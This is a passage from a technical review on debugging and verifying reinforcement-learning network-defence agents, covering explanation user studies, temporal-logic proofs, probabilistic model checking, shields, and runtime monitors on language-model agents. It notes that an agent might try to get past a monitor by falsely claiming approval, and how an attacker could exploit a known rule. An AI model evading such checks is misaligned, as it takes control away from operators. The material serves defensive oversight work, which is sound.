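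### Whether explanations help people find faults

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which describes two agents that played the video game Space Invaders about equally well, although one could not see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent and tried to pick the faulty one. They then studied 20 pairs of images, each showing a moment from the game and a slightly altered version in which the agent would have acted differently.

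Of the 30 participants who saw altered images generated by a neural network, 17 picked the faulty agent before the explanations and 27 afterwards. None had identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60 per cent did with the explanations. Another 30 participants instead saw the most similar real moments from earlier games. The number who answered correctly fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance. These images often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, which made the important difference hard to find.

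This study suggests that people who rely on replay can miss faults. The first group did little better than guessing after watching an entire game, because the fault was not visible in the agent's ordinary behaviour. A network-defence agent could have a similar fault that appears only when an operator changes an input. However, the study had no group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time and thought.

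*ACTER* found a less encouraging result when it tested whether its alternative action sequences taught people to diagnose crashes. After studying the explanations, participants had to identify, without help, which action to change in new examples. They succeeded in 42.59 per cent of cases, compared with 42.22 per cent for participants whose explanations identified the responsible actions but offered no alternatives.

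In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was trying to achieve. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
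| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting the influential parts of the screen | 22.5% |

The last method, a form of feature attribution, was no better than guessing. The reward forecast did well mainly on one goal, losing a life, because the negative rewards made that goal obvious. The most successful explanation was a recording of behaviour, the closest of the four to stepping through an episode. This is mildly encouraging for debuggers, but recognising a goal in a familiar game is easier than diagnosing a fault in a network defender.

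Combining explanation methods may help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people with a strategy game. Only those who saw both highlighted images and a breakdown of predicted rewards understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. But better understanding may not lead to better decisions. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), altered images helped people recognise the strategies of different agents, but did not help them choose the right agent for a given job.

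*ASQ-IT* (2023) is the study most relevant to interactive tools, but it is also one of the smallest, with only 13 participants. They were asked to find a fault that the researchers had created by combining two agents. Eight could search the agent's behaviour for particular situations, and the other five were given a selection of important moments. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching improved people's ability to find faulty behaviour, but 13 people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

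Rachum and colleagues know of no study that compares explanation methods on the same controlled set of faults, and they propose one. A language-model coding agent would receive a broken RL agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly while testing hypotheses. The score would be the repaired agent's performance. A control without explanations would show whether the method helped. This control is sensible, since they cite earlier work on language models in which no explanation method did better than having none.

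The proposal has no results yet, and its planned environments include traffic lights and data-centre cooling but not network defence. A method that helps a coding agent also may not help a person much. Even so, a similar test would suit strategy debuggers. Researchers could plant the backup-program fault in a gateway agent, then compare repairs made with a debugger, with Shapley values and with neither.

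### Trust and accuracy

People can like an explanation that does not help them. In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said they found the explanations useful, including the group whose answers did not improve. In *GANterfactual-RL*, by contrast, the explanations improved understanding but left participants dissatisfied. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how accurately they answered. When the explanations described the next action, more confident answers were less accurate.

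*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured trust and accuracy as twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students judged whether simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation. One style, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and gave written reasons on request.

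| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | "What if" explanation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The "what if" explanations described how the AI's recommendation would change if part of the alert were different. They improved accuracy over the confidence bar and written reasons, but took the most time and effort. They did not differ statistically significantly from the hybrid style. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and novices tended to trust them too much.

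Average trust and accuracy rose together here, but the averages do not show whether people trusted the AI's correct recommendations and rejected its wrong ones, as well-calibrated users would. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", although it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. If the AI were right on 82 per cent of alerts, someone who accepted every recommendation would also score 82 per cent without using the explanations. The paper does not report the AI's accuracy, and the study had no group without explanations.

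Researchers could test trust better with the false alarm, by showing operators the agent's decision to block traffic during the backup program's failed logins, mixed with decisions to block real attacks. A useful explanation would lead operators to reject the block caused by the false alarm and approve the others. If the explanation made them more likely to approve every block, they would trust the agent more, but more customers would be cut off by mistake.

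## Comparison with formal verification and runtime constraints

Suppose a company keeps the same data on two database servers, A and B. Its defender agent may isolate either server if an intruder gets in, but isolating A while B is down would halt the business. The company wants a guarantee that the agent never isolates the only working database server.

Test episodes without violations can show only that violations are rare. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove statements about every input a policy could receive, or every state that a model of the network could reach. If a statement is false, the verification program can often find a specific case where it fails.

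Someone has to write the property precisely first. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for language-model agents, the dominant notation is temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The database rule becomes:

G (B is down → the agent does not isolate A)

G means "at every step", and a matching rule covers the case where A is down. Even this short rule requires a decision about what "down" means. Here, A counts as working even if an intruder controls it, provided it still answers customers' queries. The agent must therefore leave a compromised A connected whenever B is down, although some companies would prefer an outage.

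### Checking a neural network over a range of inputs

A very small invented policy is enough to show how a proof works. Its inputs are the alert level on server A, a, which runs from 0 to 1, and the status of server B, b, which is 1 if B is working and 0 if it is down. The policy isolates A when the score d is positive:

h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

d = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.8

The terms h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common building block of neural networks. When B is working, d equals 2a − 0.8, so the agent isolates A once the alert level passes 0.4. The rule requires that d is never positive when b = 0.

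With b = 0, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1. Combining the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ gives a score of 0.2, which would break the rule. But the two values cannot occur together, because both depend on a. The verifier therefore splits the range at a = 0.5, where h₁ switches on:

- If a is at most 0.5, then d = −a − 0.8, which is never above −0.8.
- If a is at least 0.5, then d = a − 1.8, which is also never above −0.8.

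Two lines of algebra prove that the score is negative at each of infinitely many alert levels, so this policy never isolates A when b = 0.

Larger networks have to be split into more cases, up to 2ᵏ for k units that can each be on or off, though small networks have far fewer. A single layer of 64 ReLUs with three inputs, about the size of a gateway policy, has at most 43,745 cases, and a computer could check them all. A deep network with hundreds of inputs may have too many to check.

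Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, applied this kind of check to a learned defender for power grids. Their agent disconnects customers, generators or lines when an attack pushes the grid's frequency away from 60 Hz. In a check that took 20 minutes, they tracked a set of possible observations, with frequencies up to 80 Hz, through the network layer by layer, splitting the set wherever a unit could be either on or off.

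The check produced counterexamples when the safe range was 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, which the agent had been trained to maintain. Maiti and Dey then widened the range to 58 to 62 Hz, the limits beyond which customers' equipment suffers damage, and the check found no counterexamples. The wider range is a reasonable safety requirement, but the agent had failed the check for its original goal. The argument also has a gap, because the network outputs protective actions and the paper does not explain how the check converts them into frequencies.

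The guarantee from the database proof similarly depends on accurate inputs. If a faulty health monitor reports that B is working when it is down, the policy receives b = 1 and isolates A at any alert level above 0.4. Customers then lose access to the database, even though the proof is correct.

### Checking the policy and the network together

Probabilistic model checking combines the policy with a model of the network and calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. This is useful for policies that choose actions partly at random, because a bad state may be possible but very unlikely.

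Suppose B has just gone down. At each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of coming back. There is also a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm on A, and the policy responds to 5 per cent of these by isolating A. The chance of losing both databases is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent per step. The model has three states:

| State | Chance of moving there from "one database down" |
|---|---|
| Both databases working | 10% |
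| One database down | 89.9% |
| No database available | 0.1% |

Let x be the probability that the outage ends with no database available. Either this happens at the next step, or the system stays where it is and faces the same probability again:

x = 0.001 + 0.899x

This gives x = 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. A company with 20 such outages a year would have an 18 per cent chance of losing both databases at least once. For a time limit, the program repeats the calculation step by step, giving a probability of 0.1 per cent after one step, 0.19 per cent after two and 0.65 per cent after ten.

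A real model has one equation for each state, and a computer solves them together. Unlike an estimate from simulated episodes, the answer has no sampling error, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model. If false alarms are twice as common as the engineer assumed, the risk per outage doubles to about 2 per cent.

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) applied model checking to an RL agent that crosses a six-by-six grid while avoiding a moving opponent. They trained the agent for 2,000 episodes and turned its behaviour into a table of transition probabilities. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the agent was to reach its goal eventually, and how likely it was to do so within 100 steps.

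The states in their table recorded only the agent's position, although the danger also depended on the opponent's. A model of a network defender that left out the attacker's position would have the same weakness, because it would average safe and dangerous situations together.

The gateway agent's belief is another difficulty because it can take infinitely many values. An engineer could round it to 100 levels. With two hidden states (intrusion or no intrusion) and up to three stops left, the model would then have about 600 states. A model this small is easy to check, but rounding makes the result approximate.

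### Screening each action with a shield

A shield checks each action just before it takes effect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that gives the set of permitted actions in each state. If the agent chooses an action outside that set, it must take a permitted one instead.

In the example, the agent tries to isolate A while B is down. The shield prevents this, and the agent might block the intruder's address instead. Nobody has to analyse the policy, so the same shield works for a neural network of any size or for a language model.

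Shields can also help during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. With a shield, it earned a high reward early and broke the rule only a few times.

The database rule covers only the next step, which may not be enough. The agent could isolate A while B is working, as the rule allows, and the attacker could then disable B. To guarantee that one database always works, the shield has to account for what the attacker might do next.

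*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) calculates a shield of this kind for a five-machine network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Little work published in 2025 and 2026 covers verifying cyber-defence policies, and even this paper analyses a model of a network rather than a trained policy.

In the model, the attacker and defender take turns. At least three machines must stay in operation, and the attacker must never have compromised or destroyed both the database and the backup. The attacker may try to destroy machines at most twice. The calculation works backwards from failure:

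1. Mark every position that already breaks a rule.
2. Mark each position where the attacker has at least one move to a marked position.
3. Mark each position where every move by the defender leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The defender can obey the rules forever from any unmarked position, whatever the attacker does. The shield allows only moves that lead to unmarked positions.

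The model has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already break a rule. The procedure marked another 26,270 from which the attacker could force a violation within four moves. The starting position was among the 23,730 left unmarked, so a safe defence exists.

A defence can pass a safety check and still protect the network poorly. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained an attacker and a defender against each other under the shield on three versions of a network, all of which passed the safety check, and measured the share of machines that stayed clean. The share was 54 per cent on the original network, 81 per cent after they removed a forgotten remote-access link, and 23 per cent on a more densely connected version.

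The shield would be hard to use on a live network, because it requires information about intrusions that the defender has not yet detected. It also would not enforce the company's rule, because Hsain and Almuhammadi's rule treats an isolated database as safe, and in their worked example the defender isolates the only database.

When outcomes depend on chance, a shield can limit the probability of a bad one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees of this kind, but only for a finite model whose safety-related probabilities are already known. The 2026 work on adaptive shields estimates the model from data instead. An agent may then have to try an action to find out whether it is safe, so its designers must trade safety against learning.

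### A logic solver in the decision loop

Some constraints are too complicated to check by looking up one fact. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an RL agent with a logic solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

The agent defended simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices. Detectors gave each device a risk score, but there was not enough energy to run them all at once. When the agent chose to switch on more detectors, the solver looked for a combination that stayed within the expected energy limit and left every device with a minimum number of detectors. If none existed, the network stayed unchanged, and the agent received a penalty and chose again.

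This check increased the agent's reward in every test, by between 17 and 70 per cent. The attacker achieved its goal of capturing half the devices in well under 1 per cent of test runs.

However, the agent checked two other constraints only after acting, one on the energy it had used and one on the losses from wiping healthy devices. Dutta and colleagues explain that some effects are too uncertain to predict and that checking everything in advance may take too long. Checking afterwards would be little use for the database rule, since the customers would already have lost access.

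The design also lets the agent infer new constraints from repeated bad results. To learn the database rule this way, an agent would first have to cause several outages, so rules that people already know should go into the solver from the start.

### Explanation scores as a gate

A gate can also depend on how well the agent can support its decision. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents a system with two learned policies. One looks for threats to stop, and the other is rewarded for opposing unjustified actions. A causal model learned from past network data restricts the order of steps, so the system cannot go straight from a first alert to a disruptive response.

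The system then calculates an explanation score between 0 and 1:

score = w₁ · clarity + w₂ · completeness + w₃ · confidence

Clarity is higher when a few inputs account for most of the decision, completeness when the system has encountered many similar situations, and confidence when the two policies agree. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. If the score is too low or the policies disagree too much, the decision goes to a person.

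Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labelled network traffic. The system caught 96 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other detection methods. The false-alarm rate rose to 59.4 per cent without the causal model and to 21.2 per cent without the cautious policy.

These results come from classifying recorded traffic, not from acting on a network. The published rates imply that about 85 per cent of the test cases were attacks. If only one case in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would make about 95 per cent of the alarms false.

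The researchers did not test the system without the explanation gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. In their published procedure, the system simulates or executes an action before it calculates the score, but the gate would have to come first to stop a harmful action.

Even a high score would not protect the database, because the score does not depend on B. The agent could isolate A while B was down and still score highly if it had a clear reason, the situation was familiar and both policies agreed. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as "verification-aligned" rather than full formal verification. They prove, for example, that if each step has at most a 1 per cent chance of following a false link in the causal model, a 50-step investigation will contain at most 0.5 such steps on average. This limits how often the system goes wrong, but the company asked for a guarantee that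 it never does.

### Where the guarantees stop

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines in the network. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, each machine has five possible conditions, so every extra machine multiplies the number of states by five. Under the same rules, the 13-machine CAGE 2 network would have 59 billion states, and the 37-machine network used by Nyberg and colleagues would have about 3.5 × 10²⁷. Engineers can group similar machines or leave out details, but then they have to show that the simpler model is accurate enough.

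A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. An agent could obey the database rule and still disconnect the only server that lets employees log in, or never take any action at all.

Some specifications therefore require action as well as restraint. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a program that checks a language-model agent's entire plan before any of it runs. In one test, the agent played a junior security analyst, and the researchers wrote seven properties that its plans had to satisfy. One forbids isolating a machine before a human approves it, and another forbids plans that never isolate the machine.

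The real system may not behave like the model used for formal verification. Emerson and colleagues found that several of the defender's actions did not work as intended in the original CAGE 2 simulator, so a proof based on the published description would not have held there. The difference between model and system could be larger on a live network.

### Whether a few hard rules are enough

One response to these limits is for an organisation to set conditions on the few actions that could do the most damage, instead of verifying the whole agent. For example, rules could forbid the agent from isolating the last working database, wiping a disk before copying it, or shutting the gateway without human approval. Checking the database rule requires knowing only whether the other server is working, so the size of the network does not matter.

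This approach already appears in systems built on language models. *GURU* (2026), which automates engineering work, uses a rules engine to check every consequential action against hard limits before it can reach a tool. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies a similar monitor to a small incident-response agent. The monitor blocked destructive repairs when approval was missing or out of date. It took its facts from ordinary software, not the language model, so the agent could not bypass it by claiming to have approval. The evaluation covered only four scenarios, which is enough to show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform in a real incident.

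Of the methods in this section, hard rules probably give the most benefit for the effort. One weakness is that small mistakes can add up without any single action breaking a rule. The aggressive agent tested by Nyberg and colleagues did most of its damage by repeatedly disabling healthy machines, and a rule about databases would have prevented little of it. A limit on how many machines the agent may isolate at once would help more.

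An attacker can also exploit a rule. An intruder who knows that the agent will not isolate the last working database could take database B offline and then attack database A without being cut off. The company could reduce this risk by letting a person override the rule, or by giving the agent a milder response, such as making the database read-only.

### Using inspection and proof together

An operator can use a fault found in a debugger to write a rule. Suppose the operator steps through an episode and sees the agent isolate A while B is down. The screen shows that the agent had received "B is working", but this reading was 20 minutes old because the health monitor had crashed. The operator could add a rule that treats any reading older than one minute as "down". A verifier could then check whether the policy obeys the rule for every alert level, and a shield could enforce it in the meantime.

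*Agentproof* (2026) converts each rule into a small state machine, which it uses to check every path through an agent's planned workflow before deployment and to monitor events while the agent runs.

Operators can also use counterexamples from formal verification to choose which episode to inspect. For example, a model checker might report a sequence in which B goes down, a false alarm appears on A, and the agent isolates A. The operator can load this sequence into the debugger, see how the belief and action probabilities changed, and stage the same events on the digital twin. If the twin behaves as predicted, the fault is real. Otherwise, the model needs correcting, and any proofs based on it need repeating.

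*AgentRFC* (2026) automates part of this process for the protocols that AI agents use to communicate. A model checker searches for a short sequence of steps that breaks a rule and saves it to a file, and another program replays it against the working software. *AgentRFC* checks each of its 11 rules separately because a combined check would stop at the first violation and might hide the others.

A shield's log is another source of episodes to inspect. If the shield blocks the agent 50 times in a week, customers may not notice, but the policy has a problem that would matter as soon as the shield received a wrong reading. An operator who saw only the actions that took effect would think the agent had learned to protect the database.
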